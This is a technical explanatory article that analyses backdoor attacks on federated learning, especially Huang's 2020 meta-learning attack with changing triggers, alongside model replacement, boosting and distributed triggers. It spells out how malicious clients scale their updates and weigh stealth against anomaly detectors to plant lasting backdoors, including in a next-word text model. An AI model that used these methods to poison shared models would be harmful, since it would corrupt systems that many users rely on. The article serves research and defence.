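# Static and changing backdoor triggers in federated learning, and meta-learning as a way for malicious clients to adapt

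## Federated learning, backdoor triggers and meta-learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep private. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it to the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), a paper from Google, gave the method its standard form. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) note in *Neurotoxin* that Google has since used it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri.

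Because clients keep their training data private, the server cannot check what they trained on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore teach the shared model a backdoor, a hidden response in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger. Research before 2020 mostly assumed a static trigger, which the attacker chooses before training and never changes. Huang (2020) dropped that assumption in *Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning*. Federated training can continue for as long as a model is in use, so an attacker has time to change the target midway, and it then matters how quickly the model learns the new one.

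### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the shared model G(t), which for this purpose is just a long list of numbers. It draws m clients at random and sends each of them a copy. Client i trains on its own data for a few passes, arrives at parameters Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G(t), which is its update. The server then computes

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/m) · Σ (Lᵢ − G(t)),

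where the sum runs over the m clients of that round and η (eta) is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves. With η = 1 the old model drops out of the formula and the new one is the plain average of the m local models. This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, still count it as the most widely used way of combining updates.

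The form of the rule varies slightly between papers, and the differences can mislead. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, divide by n, the number of all participants, whereas Huang divides by m, the number drawn in the round. The same value of η therefore gives a much smaller step in their notation. The weights differ too. The 2016 version of FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data, but Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, weight all clients equally because a malicious client could overstate the size of its dataset to gain influence. They found that published experiments differ on this point, even when described as using the same baseline.

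### Backdoors and how to measure them

The main task of a model that classifies photographs is to name what is in them. The attacker adds a backdoor task, which pairs a trigger with a wrong label, called the target label. The trigger may be a patch of pixels stamped onto an image, which the attacker must add both when training the backdoor and when using it. It may also be something that already occurs in the world. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a classifier to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds, without altering the photographs. In text, the trigger can be the opening of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that completes "people from New York" with "are rude".

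To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains on a mixture of ordinary, correctly labelled examples and triggered examples that carry the target label. The ordinary examples help the model stay accurate on its main task, because a drop in accuracy would attract attention. Attack papers therefore report both the backdoor's success and main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly.

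The usual measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks that use several malicious clients, excludes test inputs whose true label is already the target. Including them can make a failed attack look partly successful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried ordinary data poisoning with a pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with "bird" as the target label. The measured backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, which is what one would expect with no backdoor, since a tenth of the pictures are birds.

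A high ASR during an attack is also poor evidence about the final model, because training continues after the attacker has left. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the lifespan of a backdoor as the number of rounds, counted from the first one without the attacker, for which accuracy on triggered inputs stays above a threshold, by default 50%. (Their wording refers to the first round below the threshold and their formula to the last round above it, so the two differ by one.) Lian and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "exposure" for success while poisoned updates are still arriving and "persistence" only for success afterwards. Twelve of the nineteen studies they coded report no attack-free period, so those studies don't measure durability.

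### Dilution, boosting and forgetting

Averaging shrinks the attacker's update. If m = 10, η = 1 and one of the ten clients is malicious, its update enters the shared model at a tenth of its size. Suppose the backdoor requires a parameter to rise by 1, and the malicious client submits that change. If the nine honest clients on balance don't change the parameter, it rises by only 0.1, which may not be enough to change any predictions.

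The malicious client also has to be present. Suppose that 6 of 100 clients are malicious, as in Huang's experiment, and that the server draws 10 clients per round, an illustrative choice which matches the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A round is free of malicious clients when all six fall among the 90 that the server leaves out. The probability of that is

(90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86 · 85) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96 · 95) ≈ 0.52.

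In about 52% of rounds, no malicious client takes part. Exactly one takes part in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 11%. The attack is harder still if only one of the six malicious clients carries a particular backdoor task. That client takes part in one round in ten on average, and it has a 35% chance of not taking part at all in a given stretch of ten rounds.

The standard remedy for dilution is boosting, which means multiplying the malicious update before sending it. In the example, the attacker multiplies the update by 10 to cancel the server's division by 10, so the parameter rises by the full 1. In general, let X be the model the attacker wants the server to adopt. The malicious client sends γ(X − G(t)) with γ = m/η, and if the other updates roughly cancel one another, the averaging rule gives G(t+1) ≈ X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who call this model replacement, argue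 that the honest updates start to cancel as the shared model converges. Their image experiments use a factor of 100 instead of 10 only because their version of the rule divides by all 100 participants.

In their single-round test, one boosted update from one client immediately raised backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost 100%, while poisoned data without boosting failed to plant a backdoor. When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, an attacker with 1% of the participants and boosting did as well as one with 20% and no boosting. However, any server that can measure updates individually can easily spot or scale down an update that boosting has made ten times as long.

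A backdoor inserted by boosting does not necessarily last. Honest clients hold no triggered examples, so their training does not penalise changes that damage the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues explain the decay with a toy case in which the attacker's model differs from the shared one in a single parameter. If the main task also uses that parameter, any later honest update may push it back, so the attacker's value becomes less likely to survive with every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues liken this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network tends to lose one task while training on another.

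Backdoors can decay quickly. Zhang and colleagues planted a conventional backdoor in a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. After the attacker left, accuracy on the backdoor fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. Their own attack, which changes only parameters that honest clients barely move, kept accuracy above 50% for 67 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one tied to green cars. They suspect that green cars are more similar to the pictures honest clients already have, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. If they are right, experiments that compare one trigger before a switch with a different trigger after it have a problem, because the two triggers may differ in difficulty to begin with.

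An attacker who changes triggers faces both dilution and forgetting. The old backdoor begins to fade because no client reinforces it anymore. The new one must be learned from scratch, and it reaches the shared model only in rounds that include a malicious client that trains on it.

### What "dynamic" means

Huang gives an example with four clients, one of them malicious. In the first episode (Huang's word for a stage of training), the malicious client writes the text "KDD" on a picture of a fish and labels it "dog", and the shared model learns to call pictures with that text dogs. In the second episode, the client writes "ACM" on a picture of a dog and labels it "spider", so the model has to learn a new pairing of trigger and label. A trigger that the attacker replaces in this way during training is a task-switching trigger. In Huang's example, the attack has to make "ACM" work in the second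 episode but doesn't have to keep "KDD" working.

Other papers use "dynamic" differently. Dao and colleagues list fixed, dynamic and distributed patterns as separate kinds of attack. Their dynamic category includes A3FL and IBA, two later attacks in which malicious clients re-optimise the trigger as the shared model changes but keep the same target label. This is almost the opposite of Huang's approach, in which the attacker picks a new trigger and has to train the model to respond to it. Re-optimising moves the trigger towards whatever the model already responds to, so the model has less to learn. Success with a re-optimised trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model can quickly learn an arbitrary new one.

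Per-input triggers come from outside federated learning. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, started from the observation that existing backdoors put the same pattern in the same place on every image. This helps defenders. Anyone who gets hold of one triggered image can cut out the trigger, stamp it on correctly labelled pictures, and retrain the model to ignore it. Salem and colleagues proposed three attacks in which the pattern and its position vary from one image to the next:

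- Random Backdoor draws the pattern at random and pastes it at a random spot from an allowed set.
- BaN (for "backdoor generating network") adds a second neural network that turns random noise into a pattern. The attacker trains this generator together with the model, so that it finds patterns the model learns well.
- c-BaN, the conditional version, also feeds the target label into the generator. Triggers for different labels can then appear in the same places, whereas the two simpler methods have to reserve separate regions of the image for each label.

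The pattern depends on noise, and in c-BaN also on the label, but not on the image it is placed on. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models were about 92% accurate on the main task, compared with 92.4% for a clean model, and they gave nearly every triggered image its target label. The attacks also evaded several defences, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which Salem and colleagues say rely on earlier triggers being fixed.

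That last result cannot be assumed to hold in Huang's setting, even though both papers appeared in 2020 with "dynamic backdoor attacks" in their titles. In Random Backdoor the trigger varies across images, but the rule that the model has to learn (a patch of this sort, in one of these places, means this label) stays the same throughout training. The trigger in Huang's example changes over time but is one fixed piece of text at any moment, so a defence that searches a model for a fixed pattern has much the same kind of thing to find before and after the switch. Salem and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, or can at least poison the training set of a model that one party trains, so there are no other clients to dilute the attack. The two categories can overlap, as in IBA, where the triggers come from a generator that the malicious clients keep training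 while the federation runs.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, uses several triggers but is not dynamic in any of these senses. The attacker cuts one pattern into pieces, and each malicious client poisons its data with a single piece. At test time, the attacker shows the model the complete pattern. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the pieces as coloured rectangles around the corners of the image and adds that the clients boost their updates. A variant in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) gives malicious clients combinations of pieces instead of single ones. In both attacks, the patterns differ between clients, but each client keeps the same pattern in every round.

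DBA is widely considered stronger and more durable than an attack with a single malicious client, but recent results from Lian and colleagues challenge much of this claim. The original comparison tested several attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. Lian and colleagues separated these effects in 875 federated training runs. Adding attackers raised ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers, with equal tuning on both sides, changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Models trained on pieces also responded to their best single piece at a median 86% of the full-trigger rate, which suggests they had learned something closer to several separate triggers than to one composite.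 These findings cover patch triggers in image classification under FedAvg, but a comparison of changing and static triggers would have the same flaw if the attacker with the changing trigger also sent more malicious updates.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", trains a model so that it can learn a new task from a few examples in a few training steps. Huang proposed using it to switch faster from one backdoor task to the next. The relevant methods search for initial parameters θ from which gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the error) quickly reaches a solution to any task in a given family.

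The best-known method of this kind is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It consists of two nested loops. The inner loop takes one task i, with a loss ℓᵢ that measures error on that task, and adapts the parameters using a handful of examples. With a single step this is

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇ℓᵢ(θ),

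where ∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop tests the adapted parameters θᵢ′ on fresh examples of the same task. It then changes the starting point θ, not the adapted parameters, so as to make the result after adaptation better. The objective is to minimise over θ the sum across tasks

Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σ ℓᵢ(θ − α∇ℓᵢ(θ)).

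A starting point that scores badly on every task can be excellent by this standard, provided that one step from it leads somewhere good.

The expense comes from the gradient that sits inside the objective. To improve θ, the outer loop has to work out how the loss after the inner step depends on where the step began, and by the chain rule the gradient for one task is

(I − αHᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓᵢ at θ, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. For a network with a million parameters, this matrix would have a trillion entries. Software can compute its product with a vector without writing out the matrix, but this still takes an additional backward pass through the network. There is one such matrix factor for each inner step, so Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*,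 consider MAML a poor match for problems that need many steps of adaptation. First-order MAML reduces the computation by replacing the matrix factor with the identity. Finn and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well on a standard image benchmark.

Nichol and colleagues then proposed something simpler still, which they named Reptile. Start at θ, train on task i for k ordinary steps, note where the parameters end up, call that point θᵢ′, and move the starting point part of the way towards it:

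θ ← θ + ε(θᵢ′ − θ).

The number ε sets how far to move. A batch version trains on n tasks separately, each time from the same θ, and moves along the average of the differences:

θ ← θ + (ε/n) · Σ (θᵢ′ − θ).

Reptile does not use second derivatives or need separate test examples within each task. Its main advantage over MAML is that it uses less time and memory, according to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020).

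Nichol and colleagues call it surprising that such a simple rule produces a model that learns quickly. With k = 1, a single gradient step per task, Reptile is just joint training, which means training one model to do well on the average of all tasks. They show how using more steps differs from joint training with a toy problem where each task is to fit a sine wave of random height and phase. The average of these waves is zero everywhere, so joint training produces a flat line and no useful starting point. Reptile with many steps per task also produces a network whose output is roughly flat at first. But after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, that network fits the whole curve, including the stretches between and beyond the points.

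Expanding the average update in powers of the step size α gives two main terms for MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile. One lowers the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. The other increases the agreement between gradients computed on different batches of the same task, so a step that helps with one handful of examples tends to help with the rest. This second term is responsible for fast learning. With k inner steps, its weight relative to the joint-training term is 2α(k − 1) for MAML, α(k − 1) for first-order MAML and α(k − 1)/2 for Reptile. Reptile therefore has the weakest meta-learning effect of the three for a given α and k, and anything it adds to joint training depends on each task getting more than one local step. The expansion is reliable only while αk is small, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in a real network.

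MAML and Reptile both assume that tasks come from a common distribution, and researchers normally test them on held-out tasks from that distribution. In the sine-wave problem, for example, the new task is another sine wave. Neither method's objective rewards a starting point for quickly learning tasks unlike the training tasks.

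## The 2020 proposal: adapting malicious clients by meta-learning

Huang treats successive backdoors as tasks in a meta-learning problem, so a shared model that has already learned several should need little training to learn the next. Malicious clients train with a new loss, in a set-up Huang calls a symbiosis network, so that their backdoors last. The server combines updates using a rule borrowed from meta-learning, so that the model learns new backdoors faster.

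### What the attacker controls

Huang assumes that the attacker fully controls some of the clients. The attacker can alter the training data, loss function and model parameters on those clients, and can change the backdoor task at any time. The attacker can also inspect the shared model's parameters, which is a weak assumption because the server sends a full copy of the model to every client it samples. A malicious client can act only in rounds when the server samples it.

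Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already given their attacker almost the same powers, including the ability to change local training between rounds. Their attacker cannot control how the server combines updates or how honest clients train. *DBA* (Xie and colleagues, 2020) sets the same limits for its distributed attack. Anbu Huang also lists no power over the server, which matters because half of Huang's method runs there.

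Unlike the earlier attacks, Huang's assumes that malicious clients cannot coordinate. When several malicious clients take part in the same round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues have them divide a single backdoored update among themselves, and Xie and colleagues have them train on agreed pieces of one pattern. In Huang's attack, each client has its own trigger and may change it independently. In the paper's schematic example, one malicious client moves to a new backdoor task while another keeps its old one. This makes the attack harder, since only one client trains the model on the new trigger.

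### Three objectives

Huang sets three objectives for this kind of attack. The local model should perform well on both the main task and the backdoor task, the backdoor should be persistent and stealthy, and the shared model should adapt quickly to a new backdoor task.

For good performance on both tasks, the client splits its data into a clean part and a poisoned part that do not overlap, and looks for parameters that maximise

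Σ P[f(x) = y] + Σ P[f(x) = π].

The client's local model is f. The left-hand sum is over clean examples x with their correct labels y, and the right-hand sum is over poisoned examples with the attacker's label π. Every example counts once, so in Huang's experiment, where about 12% of a malicious client's data are poisoned, about 12% of the terms are for poisoned examples.

Xie and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but they score the next shared model instead of the local one. A client cannot compute that score exactly, because the next shared model also depends on what other clients send. But the attacker wants a backdoor in the shared model, and a local model that satisfies Huang's version perfectly can still fail to produce one if averaging dilutes the update too much.

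Huang relies on the objective of persistence and stealth to handle that problem. These aims conflict somewhat, since a large update survives averaging better but is easier to notice. The symbiosis loss is meant to balance them automatically.

### The symbiosis loss

A malicious client minimises

loss = (1 − p) · L_class + p · L_dist.

L_class is the classification error on the client's mixed data, so it covers both the main task and the backdoor task. L_dist is the distance between the client's local model and the shared model. The weight p is the shared model's accuracy on the client's poisoned data, with the attacker's labels counted as correct, so it is in effect the attack success rate on the client's own training examples. The client measures p when it receives the shared model, before local training.

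Suppose a client has just switched from "KDD" to "ACM", and the shared model gives the attacker's label to 10% of the new triggered pictures. Then p = 0.1 and the loss is 0.9 · L_class + 0.1 · L_dist, so the client trains mostly for accuracy and can move well away from the shared model. Some rounds later, the shared model gives the attacker's label to 90% of those pictures. Then p = 0.9 and the loss is 0.1 · L_class + 0.9 · L_dist, so the client mostly tries to stay close to the shared model. The weight on accuracy relative to distance falls from 9 to 1/9.

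Huang reasons that when p is high, the shared model already does what the attacker wants, so the client has good reason to stay near it. When p is low, the shared model may be far from suitable parameters, so the client should concentrate on learning. The rule also lets the client respond if honest updates weaken the backdoor, because p falls and the client puts more weight on training the next time the server selects it. The adjustment is coarse, though, since the client cannot respond between the rounds in which it is selected, and p stays at its initial value throughout local training, even after the local model has learned the trigger.

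#### How it differs from a hand-set weight

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a loss of the same form,

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano,

where L_ano measures how unusual the model looks to the server's anomaly detector. It can be a simple distance from the shared model or something more elaborate. The attacker picks α in advance, and Huang's p corresponds to 1 − α. Huang objects that a fixed weight is inflexible and may cause training to diverge or get stuck at a local optimum.

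Huang also attributes the hand-set weight to Xie and colleagues, but their published objective has no distance term. They train on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the value they set by hand is the boosting factor. The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is therefore the right comparison for the symbiosis loss.

An attacker who sets α by hand can adjust it to suit the detector, putting more weight on closeness if the detector is strict. But the value of p depends only on how well the backdoor works. Just after a switch, p is low, so the loss does little to keep the update small, even if the detector is strict. If the server can inspect individual updates, I would expect a malicious one to stand out most at this point.

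At the other extreme, p = 1 removes L_class from the loss, so the client trains on neither the main task nor the backdoor task and only moves its model towards the shared model. This conflicts with the aim of persistence, because the client stops reinforcing the backdoor as soon as it works perfectly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also stop training early, once the loss on the backdoor examples falls below a threshold. But they measure that loss on the attacker's own model during training, so the client has already learned the backdoor when it stops and still submits what it learned.

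#### Two losses in different units

Distance may not account for 90% of the loss even though its weight is 0.9, because L_class and L_dist have different units. L_class is an error averaged over examples, and a ten-class model that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. L_dist depends on the number of parameters and on how the client measures distance, which Huang does not specify.

Suppose a network has 2.7 million parameters, the size that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and every parameter differs from the shared model's by 0.01. The squared differences sum to 270 and average 0.0001. If the client uses the sum, the distance term adds 27 to the loss even with p = 0.1, far more than the classification term. If it uses the mean, the distance term adds only about 0.00009, even with p = 0.9. Both are natural readings of "distance", and the choice between them can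 reverse the behaviour that the worked example describes.

The weight α has the same problem in principle, but the attacker corrects for it by trial and error, keeping whichever value works for the chosen distance. Using accuracy as the weight removes that correction, so the symbiosis loss would still need a tuned constant in front of L_dist.

#### Two descriptions of p

In the text, Huang describes p as the performance of the shared model and, for classification, simply as its accuracy. In the printed algorithm, p is its accuracy on the client's poisoned data. Suppose the shared model is 92% accurate on clean pictures and gives the new target label to 10% of triggered ones. For a client with 12% poisoned data, accuracy on the whole dataset is

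0.88 · 0.92 + 0.12 · 0.10 ≈ 0.82.

With p = 0.82, the client would put most of the weight on staying close to the shared model just when it has a new trigger to learn. The algorithm's definition gives p = 0.1. Huang's justification refers to performance on new adversarial examples, so the algorithm's definition is almost certainly the intended one.

### The retained local model

An honest client begins each round by overwriting its local model with the shared one. In Huang's algorithm, a malicious client instead continues training the local model from the last round it took part in, and uses the shared model only to measure p and L_dist. Huang gives no starting value for a malicious client's first round, when it has no earlier local model, but the shared model is the obvious choice.

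The stated reason for keeping the local model is that new poisoned examples may look nothing like earlier data, so overwriting the model could hurt performance. Keeping it helps little in the first round after a trigger switch, because the local model has not seen the new trigger either. It could help from the next round the client takes part in, because the local model has by then learned the new backdoor, while the shared model has received only a diluted version of it.

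Keeping the local model also changes what the client sends. Its update is the difference between its new local model and the current shared model, which splits into two parts:

(new local model − retained model) + (retained model − shared model).

Only the left-hand part comes from this round's training, while the right-hand part is the gap that has accumulated since the client last participated. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, the client last participated ten rounds ago on average.

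For example, suppose a parameter was 2 in both models when the client last took part, and honest clients have since raised it to 3 in the shared model. If the malicious client's copy is still 2 after training, its update for that parameter is −1. Full boosting then returns the parameter to about 2 in the shared model, undoing the honest clients' progress. The distance term counteracts this, but its weight is smallest just after a switch. The damage would probably be worst early in training, before honest updates start to cancel one another.

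The attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues starts from the current shared model and uses a low learning rate to find a backdoored model nearby, so its update includes no such gap. Even at p = 1, a client that started from the shared model would have nothing to change and would send an update of zero, whereas a client with a retained model sends whatever part of the gap it has not yet closed.

### From MAML to a rule for the server

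For fast adaptation, Huang wants the shared model to learn features that are useful for all tasks. The derivation starts from the objective

minimise over θ: Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ*),

where θ stands for the shared model's parameters and θᵢ* for the optimal parameters for task i. Huang describes this as the same problem as MAML, but the notation hides an important difference. In the objective of Finn and colleagues, the adapted parameters depend on θ, which gives the outer loop something to improve. If θᵢ* is literally the best solution to task i, it does not depend on θ, and the sum is the same for every starting point. The objective makes sense only if θᵢ* means the parameters that a client reaches by training from θ.

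Huang then gives two reasons for not using MAML itself. It needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and it needs extra data on the server, which would violate privacy. The first objection is fair, although first-order MAML already addresses it. The second is weaker, because a client could set aside some of its own data to test the adapted parameters and send only the resulting gradient.

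In place of MAML, Huang proposes to keep the shared model close to every task's solution:

minimise over θ: ½ · Σ ‖θ − θᵢ*‖².

The double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. If the θᵢ* stay fixed, the gradient of this expression is Σ (θ − θᵢ*). A step of size 1/n in the opposite direction, with n the number of tasks in the round, gives

θ ← θ + (1/n) · Σ (θᵢ* − θ).

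This is the batch version of Reptile with its step size ε set to 1, and it also looks a good deal like FedAvg.

#### Points and sets of solutions

Nichol and colleagues make a similar argument for Reptile, but they measure the distance from θ to the whole set of optimal solutions for a task, because many settings of a network's parameters can solve the same task equally well.

An example with two parameters shows why this matters. Suppose any point whose first coordinate is 1 solves task A, and any point whose second coordinate is 1 solves task B. Starting from (0, 0), the nearest solutions are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The sum of squared distances to these two fixed points is smallest at (½, ½), which solves neither task. The sum of squared distances to the full solution sets is smallest at (1, 1), which solves both. Repeated averaging can approach (1, 1) if we recompute the nearest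 solutions after each step. From (½, ½), they are (1, ½) and (½, 1), whose average is (¾, ¾), and so on.

Huang's clients train again in every round, so the procedure may work better than the printed objective suggests. Even so, Huang builds on Nichol and colleagues' distance argument, which they call informal and tell readers to take much less seriously than their analysis of gradients.

Retaining the local model for persistence also breaks an assumption behind Reptile, the method meant to provide fast adaptation. Reptile starts training on each task from θ, so θᵢ* − θ is the change produced by training on that task. Huang's malicious clients, whose tasks are supposed to benefit, start from their retained local models instead. Their updates therefore also include the existing gap between those models and θ.

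#### Clients as tasks

Huang turns federated training into meta-learning by treating each client as a task and drawing clients as drawing tasks. With 6 malicious clients among 100, 94% of the tasks are honest clients' versions of the main task, and the other 6% mix the main task with a backdoor. A starting point that suits these tasks overall may not be a good one for learning a new trigger, since few of them involve learning a trigger.

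### Who applies the factor λᵢ

The rule so far does nothing about dilution. Huang therefore adds boosting, in the form of a factor λᵢ (lambda) for each client:

θ ← θ + (1/n) · Σ λᵢ(θᵢ* − θ).

Huang says that the factor λᵢ does not affect the direction of the meta-gradient, the combined step that the server takes. This is true of each update on its own, and of the combined step if all clients have the same factor. But boosting works by giving malicious clients a larger factor, which turns the combined step toward their updates. If an honest client sends (1, 0) and a malicious one sends (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) when both factors are 1. When the malicious client's factor is 10, the average is (0.5, 5), which points almost entirely in the malicious direction.

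In the printed algorithm, each client sends the server its λᵢ along with its update, and the server multiplies the two. Huang gives no values for λᵢ and does not say what honest clients send, though 1 would be the natural choice. A server that follows this procedure lets each client decide how much its own update counts, with no upper limit. Clients can also abuse the dataset-size weights in the original FedAvg, but those weights add up to one, so a client that lies can at most replace the shared model with its own.

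An attacker who controls only clients cannot make a server adopt such a rule. Some servers could not apply it anyway, because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined updates and so leaves the server no individual update to multiply. Huang's own outline of federated learning has clients send their parameters for "secure aggregation", although Huang may be using the term loosely.

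The simplest fix is for the malicious client to multiply its update before sending it, as in the attacks of Bagdasaryan et al. and Xie et al. This produces exactly the same shared model and stays within Huang's threat model.

Malicious clients that cannot coordinate still risk boosting too much. If two of them take part in the same round and each multiplies its update by enough to cancel the averaging, the shared model moves by the full amount of both changes. Such overlaps occur in about 11% of rounds if the server draws 10 clients per round, and under Huang's assumptions the malicious clients would not know about one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoid this problem by having malicious clients share one update. When Xie and colleagues had all their malicious clients send boosted updates in a single round, the attack performed poorly on all four datasets because the combined change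 ruined main-task accuracy.

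## What the algebra shows about the meta-learning step

Before Huang adds the factor λᵢ, the proposed server rule is ordinary federated averaging. The two formulas in the paper are

G ← G + (η/m) · Σ (Lᵢ − G) for federated averaging, and

θ ← θ + (1/n) · Σ (θᵢ* − θ) for the meta-learning step.

Huang treats each client as a task, so the number of tasks n is the number of clients m, θ is the shared model G, and θᵢ* is the model Lᵢ that client i reaches by training. With η = 1, the formulas are identical. If a parameter starts at 2 and three clients train it to 3, 2 and 7, both formulas set it to 4. Other values of η make no real difference, because Reptile has its own step size ε in the same position. Huang's version sets ε = 1, so it is a special case of the averaging formula.

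The squared-distance objective leads to the same result. Write θ̄ for the mean of the clients' solutions. If those solutions are fixed, then

½ · Σ ‖θ − θᵢ*‖² = (n/2) · ‖θ − θ̄‖² + ½ · Σ ‖θ̄ − θᵢ*‖².

The last sum does not depend on θ, so the minimum is at θ = θ̄, and one step of size 1/n reaches it exactly. Minimising this objective is therefore equivalent to averaging the clients' models.

### A known identity

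*Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (Jiang, Konečný and colleagues, 2019) had already noted this identity, observing that Reptile and federated averaging "become the same algorithms" if all clients have the same amount of data. Huang cites the paper, but only as a reason why meta-learning suits federated learning. The identity also means that a server running federated averaging is already running Reptile, so it doesn't need to turn on a separate meta-learning step.

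Nichol and colleagues themselves pointed out that batch Reptile is almost the same as an older method for spreading training over several machines. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) lists Reptile and federated averaging as the same special case of a more general algorithm. *The OCR Quest for Generalization* (2025), a paper on recognising rare alphabets, treats the equivalence as known.

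The usual versions of federated averaging and Reptile still differ in two ways. Federated averaging often weights clients by the size of their datasets, and its clients make a set number of passes over their data, so those with more data take more steps. Reptile gives every task the same weight and number of steps. Huang's averaging formula already uses equal weights, and the number of local steps is part of the clients' training, so neither difference changes what the server does.

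A rule based on MAML would be a real change from federated averaging. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) optimizes the model's performance after an adaptation step of size α. Setting α to zero turns the method into federated averaging, and the two runs are identical given the same random choices. Huang's server rule has no counterpart to α.

### Why several local steps help

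Huang's rule could still prepare a model for fast learning, because federated averaging does so to some extent. The expansion by Nichol and colleagues, described earlier, shows where this effect comes from. Suppose a client takes two steps of size α, each on a different batch of its data. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the shared model, and let H₂ be the matrix of second derivatives for the second batch. By the time the client computes its second gradient, it has already moved by −αg₁. That gradient is therefore approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁, and the whole update is

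−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁.

The left-hand part is joint training. In the other part, H₂g₁ equals on average half the gradient of the inner product g₁ · g₂, because either batch could have come first. Adding a positive multiple of it therefore makes the two batches' gradients agree more, which is the effect behind fast learning. This extra term exists only because the client took its second step from where the first one ended, and the server only averaged.

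Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without an approximation. A client's update is the sum of its K local gradients, scaled by the step size. The first gradient, taken at the shared model, is the one joint training would use. The gradient after j local steps is the one first-order MAML would use to improve performance after j steps. Federated averaging therefore adds a joint-training update to first-order MAML updates for 1 to K − 1 steps. Jiang and colleagues caution that a sum of updates need not optimise the corresponding sum of objectives.

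They also tested the effect on EMNIST-62, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. They trained on 2,500 writers and kept 900 others for testing. Each test writer's client received the shared model and fine-tuned its own copy. With five clients per round, the average accuracies after 500 rounds were:

| Local passes per round | Shared model as received | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
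| 2 | 74.7% | 82.9% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 87.8% |

More local training per round improves the fine-tuned model, up to about ten passes. But after 500 rounds, clients that make ten passes per round have trained five times as much as clients that make two, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They took a trained model and trained it for 200 more rounds with either one or ten local steps. Its accuracy had been 74.4% as received and 88.4% after fine-tuning. One step raised the accuracy as received to 83.2% but lowered the fine-tuned accuracy to 87.6%. Ten steps gave 81.2% and 88.6%. The fine-tuned results differ by only one percentage point, but the difference was consistent, since the best result with one step was below the worst with ten. A model can thus become more accurate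 as received while becoming slightly harder to adapt.

The expansion is too crude to predict these numbers. The average writer in the dataset has about 200 training images, so ten passes in batches of 20 take about 100 local steps. At the learning rate of 0.02 that Jiang and colleagues used, αk is about 2, but Nichol and colleagues rely on the expansion only when αk is small.

### What λ does to the compromise

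Huang's full rule multiplies each update by a factor λᵢ. If the malicious client's factor is larger than the others', this can turn the combined step towards that client, as in the earlier two-client example. A factor shared by all clients has the same effect as η.

Unequal factors also change what the server is minimising. The rule now follows the gradient of a weighted objective,

½ · Σ λᵢ‖θ − θᵢ*‖²,

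whose minimum is the weighted average of the clients' solutions. With ten clients, one of them malicious with λ = 10 and the others with λ = 1, the factors add up to 19. The server still divides by 10, so it moves 1.9 times as far as the weighted average.

In the earlier dilution example, where the backdoor needs a parameter to rise by 1, the weighted average would raise it by 10/19, or about 0.53. Huang's rule raises it by 1, so it reaches the malicious client's solution.

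The boosting succeeds, but it works against the stated purpose of the meta-learning step. A good starting point for many tasks is supposed to be close to all their solutions, whereas full boosting puts the shared model at the solution to one of them.

### Which tasks the model prepares for

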